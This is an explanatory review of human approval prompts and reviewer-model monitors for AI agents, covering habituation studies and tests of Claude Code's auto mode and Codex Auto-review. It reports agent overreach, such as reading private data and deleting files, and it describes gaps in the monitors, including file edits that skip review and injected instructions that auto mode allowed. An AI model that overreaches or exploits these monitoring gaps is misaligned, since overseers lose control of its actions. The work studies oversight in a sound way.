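In the invoice example, the approver reads above the buttons that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that it would go to the auditor. The statement doesn't call this a violation, so the approver has to compare the consequence with the restriction and decide for herself whether it is one.

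#### The experiment

Hossain and colleagues tested the interface with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces to make 12 decisions, half of them on requests that violated the user's restrictions. The third and fourth interfaces contained the same facts, so comparing them shows the effect of organising those facts.

| What the approver saw | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Median time per decision |
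|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The original restriction and a log in time order as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

With the conventional prompt, people approved more than half of the bad requests, even though half of all the requests they saw were bad. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the new interface reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

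Participants also answered somewhat more comprehension questions correctly with the new interface than with the log (81.7% compared with 76.7%), though this difference is uncertain too. They decided about five seconds faster than with the log, but took about twice as long as with the conventional prompt. At that rate, reviewing the analyst's 40 billing queries would take about 22 minutes instead of 11.

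The mistaken refusals would matter more in ordinary work, where most requests are fine. If the new interface produced the same rates on 1,000 requests with 30 bad ones, the approver would catch about 23 of the 30 but also refuse about 137 good requests. People would probably refuse less often once they saw how rare bad requests were, but then they might also catch fewer bad ones. Hossain and colleagues say future studies should vary how common violations are.

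#### Where the consequence statement comes from

The study gave participants accurate consequence statements. In real use, a monitor would have to produce them. The monitor records the calls the agent actually makes and ignores the agent's own account of them. When the agent writes a new file, the monitor treats everything that went into it as part of its history:

> the origins of a new file include the origins of **all** its inputs

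The monitor can therefore trace report.csv back to the raw invoices even after several rounds of copying. A legitimate summary also comes from raw invoices, so the monitor must also check how the agent produced the file. It then classifies the action as allowed, a violation, or unknown if the record is too incomplete to tell.

In a test on 120 violations, the monitor flagged 107, missed seven and classified six as unknown. It raised false alarms on five of 120 harmless actions. It flagged 69 of the 80 cumulative violations, but would have caught only 16 without its record of earlier steps and 30 without the user's own restriction.

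The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tried this with two small models, using attacks that led the models to break the user's restrictions. Blocking both violations and unknowns reduced runs with unauthorized effects from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model, and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. When parts of the record were missing, blocking the unknowns cut completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a person instead, with a clear statement of what evidence is missing. This would reserve the approver's time for cases the software can't decide.

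#### The risks of a summary

An approver who relies on a consequence statement is trusting the monitor. If the statement is confident but wrong, she may accept it without checking, which is the same over-reliance the interface was meant to reduce. The links to supporting events help only if she opens them.

A short statement can also leave out too much. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved seven of 30 bad requests with the new interface and seven with the log. The numbers are small, but the interface should have been most useful in cases like these. Hossain and colleagues think approvers may need a diagram of how the agent produced the file, or a step-by-step account, instead of a single statement.

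They also propose a follow-up study that would give approvers deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries and measure how many they catch. Until someone runs it, we don't know whether people would check a summary that usually turns out to be right.

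## Why people approve by routine: the evidence

People have little reason to check a summary that is nearly always right or a prompt that is nearly always harmless. If the analyst approves 200 harmless requests in a row, she gets the same result whether she reads them or not. Her attention will also tend to fade, even if she doesn't decide to pay less. Psychologists call this habituation, a weaker response to something that keeps recurring. Users of AI agents complain about a version of it called approval fatigue, in which they stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough prompts.

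### How repeated warnings lose attention

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains habituation with a theory from 1970. According to the theory, people form a mental model of something when they first see it, then automatically compare what they see next with that model, without noticing. If the two match, they rely on the model and look less closely at what is in front of them. This is a problem for permission prompts because the box and the buttons look the same every time, and the part that matters may be a few words in the middle.

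In a 2015 brain-imaging study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres fell sharply after people had seen a warning only twice, and fell further after that.

Vance and colleagues then followed 15 people for five days. Each day the participants lay in a scanner and looked at 260 images, including 40 security warnings that each appeared four times. They had to rate how severe each warning was, which gave them a reason to read it. But their eyes came to rest on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and only 7.35 on the fifth. The researchers also included new images every day so they could separate habituation from tiredness. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

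People don't usually see 260 images in 15 minutes at work, though, and those who look less at a warning might still make the right decision about it.

### Permission warnings on people's own phones

To measure decisions, Vance and colleagues ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students. Every weekday the students downloaded three apps to their own Android phones, from a store that the researchers secretly ran, and ranked the apps. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested.

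The students had instructions to reject any app that requested permission to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. They passed a quiz on this list before starting, and they risked losing course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

Participants rejected 87% of the risky apps at first, but only 64% by the end of the three weeks. They still knew which permissions were dangerous. In a survey afterwards, they rated their concern about the four risky permissions at 6.03 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.97 for the harmless ones.

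The researchers randomly split the students into two groups. One group always saw warnings with the same design, and its rejection rate fell from 87% to 55%. The other group saw warnings whose design kept changing, with new colours, symbols or animations, and its rate fell only to 76%. Both groups had the same instructions and faced the same risks, so the difference is good evidence that fading attention caused much of the decline. Fading attention may also explain the 11-point drop in the second group, or the students may have noticed that nothing bad happened to their phones.

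For the unchanging design, the statistical model that Vance and colleagues fitted comes to roughly this:

> log-odds of rejecting a risky app = 2.08 − 0.027 × n

Here, n is the number of warnings the student has already seen, and the odds are the chance of rejecting the app divided by the chance of installing it. Each warning lowers the odds by less than 3%, which nobody would notice. But the students saw about 4.7 warnings a day, or 71 over the 15 days, and after 71 warnings the formula gives a rejection rate of 54%. (It leaves out the overnight recovery. After a break of a day or more, the odds of rejecting a risky app were about twice as high.)

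A developer who works with an agent can easily see 71 prompts in a day. Her numbers shouldn't be put into the students' formula, because the pace and stakes are different, but she also gets fewer nights of rest than they did for the same number of prompts.

Other experiments, which Vance and colleagues summarise, are closer to the case of one bad request among many good ones. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its text, and only 14% noticed immediately. In a later experiment by the same researchers, the share who noticed a change fell to about a third when the dialog appeared more often. Sunshine and colleagues found that people remembered how they had answered earlier warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk had changed.

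Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Let the Agent Do It?* that earlier studies of Android permissions found limited comprehension among users as well as limited attention, so a more noticeable prompt wouldn't be enough by itself.

### What Claude Code users approve

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August, it put the figure at 97%. It also reported that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

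A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself, but comparing it with how users treat plans is more informative. Users reject plans 13 times as often as individual requests, so they don't agree to everything the agent proposes. Fading attention could explain the difference, but there are other possible explanations. Rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a better one, and it disrupts little because the work hasn't started, while refusing a command interrupts work that is under way. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands are.

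The approval rate rose from 93% to 97% in about five months, so the share of refusals fell by more than half. Anthropic doesn't explain why. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may have made fewer bad requests. Auto mode also became available during that time, and people who switched to it no longer answer most prompts, so the two figures may describe different groups of users.

Neither figure includes people who no longer see prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Turning prompts off goes further than clicking "allow" without reading them.

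### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, which ran in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

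The testers caught the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. Anthropic's reviewer model blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That decline looks like habituation, but it accounts for only a small part of the failure, because testers were already approving about 83% of the dangerous commands early in the session. They may have brought a habit of approving from other work, failed to understand the commands, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage.

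Some of the drop from 17% to 5% could reflect which testers were still clicking rather than a change in anyone's attention. Testers who click without reading get through prompts faster, so they may be overrepresented among those who reached 50 prompts. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers got that far or how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result doesn't show whether every tester reads about one prompt in seven or one tester in seven reads every prompt. A company should reduce the number of prompts if everyone skips most of them, but choose its approvers more carefully if only some people read them.

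Anthropic also had an interest in a low human score, which supports its decision to make auto mode the default. It published the experiment in an article defending that decision. It chose the commands and judged them "clearly dangerous", but it didn't publish them. It also didn't report how often testers refused harmless prompts, so we can't tell how much the danger affected their answers.

The testers weren't working on their own projects. A developer might read more carefully if a bad command could delete her own database. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and a developer at work may have a deadline that the testers didn't. The catch rate in ordinary work could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher for manual approval to catch even half of the dangerous commands.

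### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

People did much better in a different experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people in the United States who don't work in the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing the plans for a trip. The assistant took 18 actions, and everyone saw the same plain descriptions of them, such as "Book your 6:00 AM airport ride for $35". The user's instructions required 11 of these. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a budget.

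Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

- The participant allowed or denied every action.
- A model let some actions through and asked the participant about the rest.
- The participant wrote four rules in advance, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | Approving every action | Model screens first | Own rules |
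|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, rules that participants set in advance blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than having them approve each action, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 32.1 points. The rules also blocked 14.5 points less than the design with the model, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so their sense of control didn't show how well a design protected them.

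In the design with model screening, the model referred all seven overreach actions to participants, who approved 46.1% of them. The screening spared participants eight prompts about harmless actions but didn't make them more likely to refuse overreach actions.

#### Why the rules gave so little protection

The participants who wrote rules chose "ask me first" over "do it automatically" or "never" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant asked. When it did ask, they approved 133 of 199 overreach actions (66.8%). Another 15 ran automatically, so participants had approved most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under the rules.

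Some participants may have chosen "ask" because the categories were too broad. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride as well as the lounge pass. That can't be the whole explanation, because 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask" for the private-information category, where both actions were overreach. However, they didn't know in advance which actions would come up, so keeping the decision open was reasonable.

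The table shows how often participants approved each overreach action when the assistant asked.

| Overreach action | Approving every action | Own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
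| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 66.8% |

The two columns aren't a fair comparison because everyone in the first group answered all seven prompts, while people in the second group saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask" for that kind of action. Anyone who felt strongly about private messages could have chosen "never" and so be missing from the second column. This can't explain the whole gap, though. The "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions, and if we count all of those as refusals, the second group still approved 133 of 230, or 57.8%.

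Yan can't explain why people approved more under their own rules. They may have felt that the rules had already dealt with the worst requests. Or they may have taken the prompt as a sign that the system was working, since they had asked to be consulted.

Assignment to the three designs was also not fully random. Yan first assigned participants at random, but then recruited more people only for the group with rules, which had fallen behind in numbers, and these later participants might differ from the rest. Among the 94 participants from the original random assignment, the rules did even worse, blocking 25 points less than approving every action. Only 16 of those participants had rules, so the estimate is imprecise, but the extra recruitment evidently didn't create the result.

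#### Approval can be a real choice

Participants in this study may have noticed some of the overreach and approved it anyway. Nobody had asked the assistant to call the airport, but most people were probably glad to have the flight confirmed. If that action is excluded, participants who approved actions one at a time let through 32% of the overreach instead of 40%. Someone might also read "Add $12 travel insurance" carefully and decide to buy it.

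The answers people gave before the task show more clearly that they depart from their own stated wishes. Yan had asked everyone about similar cases, such as an assistant reading their private messages without being asked. Participants with rules were later prompted about 56 overreach actions of a kind they had answered "never" to, and they approved 24. Some may have changed their minds when they saw a concrete case, and others may have clicked without much thought. Either would be easier because the money and messages weren't real.

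### Why the catch rates differ so much

People in Yan's study who had to approve or reject every action blocked bad requests at more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The table compares the two experiments with the field experiment on Android phones.

| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's participants, approving every action | Vance and colleagues' students, unchanging warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
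| Main task | Coding | Judging the assistant's actions | Ranking apps |
| Number of prompts | More than 50 in some sessions | 18 in about ten minutes | About 71 in three weeks |
| Bad requests | One per session | 7 of 18 | More than a third |
| What the prompt showed | A command | A plain sentence | Permissions, including any from a list of four to refuse |
| Bad requests refused | 13.6% | 59.6% | 87% at first, 55% at the end |

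No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time with the same people, so what follows is inference.

The number of prompts probably explains only a little of the gap. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in their sessions, when they had seen relatively few prompts, and that is still far below 59.6%.

The wording probably matters more. "Permanently delete an old work timesheet" is easy to understand, while a shell command can hide the same effect in an abbreviation. Hossain and colleagues' experiment with approval interfaces supports this, because people refused more of the bad requests when the prompt gave them more information.

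People probably also review requests better when that is their main task. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions, "like supervising a new assistant". Anthropic's testers had coding to do, and each prompt delayed their next step. But the students with the Android phones also had another task, and they started at 87%. They knew exactly which four permissions to refuse. Apparently people can review well in the middle of other work if they know what to look for, at least for a while.

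The share of bad requests may also matter. Someone who has turned down three odd requests in one morning is likely to read the next one. Anthropic's testers had no such warning, because they would see only one dangerous command.

One would expect people to refuse more often in Anthropic's study, because its commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, while the overreach in Yan's study was mild and sometimes welcome. The conditions in the coding study must have been bad enough to outweigh that difference.

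The analyst with the spending report is more like Anthropic's testers than Yan's participants, because she has a report to finish, sees scripts and scope names, and rarely gets bad requests. Unlike the testers, she would be exposing her own company's data, which may make her more careful.

### What developers say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, but in response to another question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions. Such answers depend on how the question is worded, and people probably overstate their care in both cases.

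A third of respondents (33.6%) said they skim requests, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. Others approved without much thought when they were in a hurry. This differs from habituation, because a developer with a deadline may notice a strange request and still decide that she has no time for it.

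In the survey, however, 76.6% of practitioners said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access. This is sensible for a coding project, where backups can undo many mistakes, but it works poorly for the spending report, where the main risk is a leak. Most respondents (61.7%) said they would never give an agent sensitive data, but to refuse such a request they would have to realise from the prompt that the data was sensitive.

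Salerno and colleagues take this as a warning for software that learns from past approvals. If a user has clicked "allow" 50 times because she was tired or late, the software shouldn't conclude that she wants it to approve requests for her. They recruited respondents largely through professional contacts and social media, so the percentages may not hold for practitioners in general.

#### Careful with code, less careful with actions

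In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about how thoroughly they check an agent's code and the actions it asks to take. They asked how often respondents approve seven types of action without close review, including running destructive commands, reading secrets and connecting to the internet.

Of the 105 developers who said they carefully review most or all generated code, 61% often approve at least one of the seven types of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate one. The measure is rather strict, since it includes developers who closely review six types of action and often approve only the seventh without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for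 using the internet or connected tools. Some of those approvals may be reasonable, such as when an agent looks up public documentation.

Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewing code and approving actions are different tasks. Developers review code after it is written and can return to it. To approve an action, they have to predict mid-task what a command will do, and its effects may never appear in the code. Developers who inspect diffs (line-by-line displays of changes) were less likely to approve without checking in four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. They may be more careful in general, or they may be used to having something concrete to check.

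For most combinations of development activity and action type, developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved the remaining requests without close review more often.

Developers who knew about the dangers didn't report being more careful either. Among those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more prompts. Developers on safety-critical systems, where a failure could hurt people, also reported less careful approval for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports from a single point in time, so they don't show that awareness makes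 people careless. But a company that relies on warning its staff about past incidents should probably test whether the warnings lead them to refuse more of the requests they should refuse.

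## Handing the review to another model

Since warnings about past incidents may not make people more careful, a company might stop asking them and let a reviewer model decide instead. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review both work this way. The argument for them goes roughly like this:

1. People approve most requests by routine, so they miss most of the bad ones.
2. A model doesn't tire, so it reads the fiftieth request as carefully as the first.
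3. A reviewer model that is separate from the agent isn't under pressure to finish the task.
4. So a separate model should decide.

### Testing the premises

People seem to approve requests out of habit when they have other work and nearly every request is harmless. But participants in Yan's study, whose only job was to judge the assistant's actions, refused about 60% of the actions that overreached. The evidence therefore supports taking the decision away from a busy user more than from someone with the time and knowledge to review requests properly.

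A model's reviewing does seem to hold up over long sessions. In the experiment with planted commands, Anthropic found that testers caught fewer commands as sessions got longer, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. But a model's decisions can still be inconsistent. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) put the same requests to auto mode twice and got the same answer 95.4% of the time. In the second run, auto mode allowed 80 calls that it had correctly refused in the first. Its mistakes may also be more widespread than those of a tired person, who may skip one prompt but read the next. A model that misjudges a certain kind of request will probably do so for every user.

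The premise about pressure comes from Trębacz and colleagues, who argue that a reviewer whose only job is to judge proposed actions has no task to finish, and that a separate reviewer is also easier to test and improve. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Shall We Approve?*. They tested YoloFS, a system that shows a coding agent what each command changed and leaves the agent to undo any damage. In 102 tasks where a command secretly damaged a file, the agent undid nothing in 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. Overall, 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 6.9% when a separate model saw a similar record of changes and decided whether to keep them. The separate model also made its judgement at a different point in the process, so separation may not explain the whole difference.

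A separate reviewer is not necessarily independent, though. In March 2026, auto mode's reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which people also used as the agent, so both might misread a request the same way. The reviewer's developer also has a reason to make it lenient, because users dislike interruptions.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also depends on the reviewer having the information to tell a good request from a bad one. A model that can't see whose data a command deletes won't judge the command better by reading it more carefully.

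### How auto mode decides

Most of an agent's actions in auto mode never reach the reviewer:

| What the agent wants to do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Read or search files, or do something one of the user's narrow rules allows | It runs without review |
| Create or edit files inside the project folder | It runs without review |
| Run other shell commands, fetch web pages, use outside tools, start other agents or change files elsewhere | The reviewer model decides |

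Anthropic exempts edits inside the project because developers can inspect them later through version control, which records the changes to a project's files.

The reviewer first makes a quick check, answering only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. Actions that pass this check run. For the few that fail, the reviewer checks again and reasons step by step before deciding. Both checks use the same prompt except for the final instruction, so the software can reuse most of the processing from the first check.

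The reviewer is prompted to judge an action by its actual effects. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer should evaluate the script's contents. It should treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user approves it, and read "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction.

Users can change three parts of the prompt: the places the reviewer trusts, the kinds of action it blocks, and the exceptions. By default, the reviewer trusts only the code project the agent is working in. The analyst's company would probably want to add its billing service to the trusted places, since the reviewer might otherwise treat the service as external.

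### The March results: fewer interruptions, more misses

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check reduces the number of harmless actions blocked from 850 to 40 in every 10,000, but it also lets through more than twice as much overreach. Anthropic could have kept the stricter check and interrupted people more often. Although the reviewer's job isn't to finish the task, Anthropic chose this balance partly so that the agent could finish it.

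The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases. If the reviewer missed nine of them, its true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent to more than it covered. For example, if the analyst had approved one query to the billing records, the reviewer might take this as permission for a query that also returns the contracts. Anthropic tried changing the instructions, but every fix it tried did more harm than good.

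This is hard to fix because the reviewer has to rely on the user's words to determine what the user wants. When Sharma and colleagues wrote an instruction to make a particular call into the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they tried.

### The August results

Anthropic published further results in August 2026 to support making auto mode the default. Its reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, including 800 that the human testers approved. The testers caught only six that the reviewer allowed.

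The testers would have added little as a second check after auto mode. They caught about 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Together, auto mode and the testers would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. People who saw only a few difficult requests might do better than testers who had to answer every prompt, but the experiment didn't test that.

Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this experiment. It also chose commands that were "clearly dangerous", which are probably easier for a model to recognise than an overreach that looks like ordinary problem-solving.

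#### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

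This is closer to ordinary use than the planted commands, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two modes because users chose their own mode. Anthropic had advised them to keep reviewing high-stakes work themselves. If they followed that advice, the agent would have had more chances to do serious harm in manual sessions.

We also don't know what share of all sessions was flagged in each mode, and the published percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, which would reverse the published result.

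#### Outside testers working with Anthropic

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. On another set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

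This is some of the better evidence in the article because the attacks came from a separate set that Anthropic couldn't prepare for. It also suggests that better information helps a reviewer. But the attacks were deliberately malicious, so we can't use the 7% to estimate how often auto mode misses ordinary overreach.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from the company Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to stop.

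The same test is more informative about Auto-review, OpenAI's reviewer. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. Some of that drop may come from the sandbox, which full access removes. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these results.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation.

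### How far auto mode has become the default

Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August 2026. It also stopped charging users on those plans for the reviewer's extra processing. Companies on its enterprise plan or using Claude through a cloud provider still had to turn auto mode on themselves.

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code start in auto mode on every plan, beginning with version 2.1.283. If auto mode isn't available, they start with manual approval. A project's settings file can't turn auto mode on, so a downloaded project can't change who reviews the agent's actions.

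In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic said it would extend the default the following week to new sessions in most Claude apps on individual and team plans. The results in the article come from Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence for an agent that handles email or calendars.

Users can still choose manual approval, but many keep the default setting, so a growing number will have a model review their agent's actions.

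### Is Auto-review itself a rubber stamp?

In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, which has a model review requests to go beyond Codex's sandbox. The original release used a version of GPT-5.4. In OpenAI's illustration of 10,000 actions, the reviewer approves 713 of the 720 requests it receives. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted the user.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests from OpenAI's staff, higher than the 97% for Claude Code's human users. OpenAI presents this as a measure of usability. Users had already approved every request in the sample, so the figure is the rate at which the reviewer agreed with them. If they approved requests out of habit, the reviewer may sometimes have agreed because it was as lenient as they were.

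The approval rate alone can't show whether the reviewer is a rubber stamp, so Trębacz and colleagues also tested it on synthetic requests that overreached, such as transferring data without permission, weakening security or making irreversible changes. The reviewer refused 90.3% of these requests, whereas a rubber stamp would have approved nearly all of them, as the reviewer did with ordinary requests. By the definition used here, the review was substantive, at least for the synthetic cases.

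We can check whether the two figures fit together. If the reviewer catches 90.3% of bad requests but refuses only 0.9% of all requests, the share of bad requests, b, has an upper limit:

> 0.903 × b ≤ 0.009, so b ≤ about 1%

The reviewer could have matched its synthetic catch rate on the staff's requests only if no more than about 1% of those requests were bad. That seems plausible for requests that users had approved. But if 3% were bad, the reviewer caught at most 30% of the bad ones. OpenAI doesn't publish an estimate of how many were bad.

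The reviewer's measured refusal rate also depends on which actions count as bad. It refused 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The rate falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. OpenAI says most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block and that its researchers often agreed with the reviewer. That may be right, but then the result depends on the developer's judgement of what is serious.

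### Independent tests of auto mode

Three outside research groups have tested auto mode on requests that are harder to judge than an obviously dangerous command. Their results don't give a general miss rate, but they show where the reviewer lacks information.

#### Ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The user's general aim is clear, but the exact targets often aren't. For example, a user might ask to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when another job with a similar name belongs to someone else. Fixed rules determine which targets the user has authorized.

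The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. The table shows how auto mode handled them.

| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that reached the reviewer | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |

Much of the problem was that file edits inside the project skip review. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the project file that listed them, which had the same effect in the simulation. The agent did this because it had a tool for editing files, not because it was trying to avoid the reviewer.

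But the reviewer did badly even on the actions it saw. It was more likely to block commands with many targets than commands with one wrong target. Ji and colleagues suggest that it judged whether an action looked broad instead of checking whether the user had authorized each target, though the mix of tasks explains part of this pattern. Auto mode blocked 9.2% of safe actions when the work affected test systems and 34.8% when it affected live systems, but the share of unsafe actions it allowed was only somewhat lower on live systems, at 74.7% compared with 88.1%.

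With auto mode, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely, compared with 29.7% without permission checks. This small improvement came entirely from restarting services, the only kind of task in which the agent did better.

The 81.0% is compatible with Anthropic's 17% because the tests used different cases. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic used overreach from its employees' real sessions. The simulated projects also stored the state of live systems in ordinary files, which makes unreviewed edits more dangerous than in many coding projects. The results are for auto mode as of April 2026, before the changes that followed Apollo's tests. Still, they show that a low miss rate on ordinary work may not hold for a vague request with similar-looking targets, such as "tidy up the old billing accounts".

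#### Calls the task doesn't need

Sharma and colleagues tested whether defences allow access that a task doesn't require. For each of 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, they generated tool calls that the task needed and others that it didn't. If the task was to update a rent payment, for example, an unneeded call might redirect a different payment to a stranger. They gave each unneeded call a weight from 1, for reading something harmless, to 27, for an irreversible action involving money or another person.

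Auto mode allowed 30% of the unneeded calls by weight, more than any of the other four defences tested. Those four allowed between 8% and 13% in their standard configurations. A list of the tools each task needs, with no limits on how the agent uses them, would have allowed 36%.

Auto mode also refused the fewest calls a task was entitled to make, between 1.3% and 2.5%, while the other defences refused at least 5%. Agents completed 89.0% of the harmless tasks in auto mode and 92.4% without it. So auto mode was lenient with both good and bad calls, as one might expect from a product meant to reduce interruptions.

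The test isn't quite fair to auto mode, which is designed to block dangerous actions, not every unnecessary one. Sharma and colleagues also had to instruct the agent to make each call they tested, without the earlier steps that would normally precede it. Still, an approver who wants to enforce least privilege shouldn't assume that auto mode will do it.

#### The same command with different effects

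The command "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but a file in the project determines what it deletes, so in some projects it might delete the source code. An approver who sees only the command can't tell which it will do.

Wu, Chen and colleagues tested this with 102 dangerous tasks, each of which had a harmless twin. The user's request and the command were identical in both, but in the dangerous version the tool also deleted or overwrote a file. Auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the matching command in 3.9% of the harmless twins. For these requests, its review was nominal in exactly the sense described earlier, since the outcome didn't depend on whether the request was bad. (The test used Claude Code's rules but a model from OpenAI as the reviewer, so Anthropic's own model might have done somewhat better.)

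Their alternative, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox first and withholds the results from the agent. It gives a reviewer model a short report of what the command changed, which protected files it read and where it tried to send data. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

| What the reviewer saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
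|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| A model's prediction of the effects as well | 3.9% | 61.8% |
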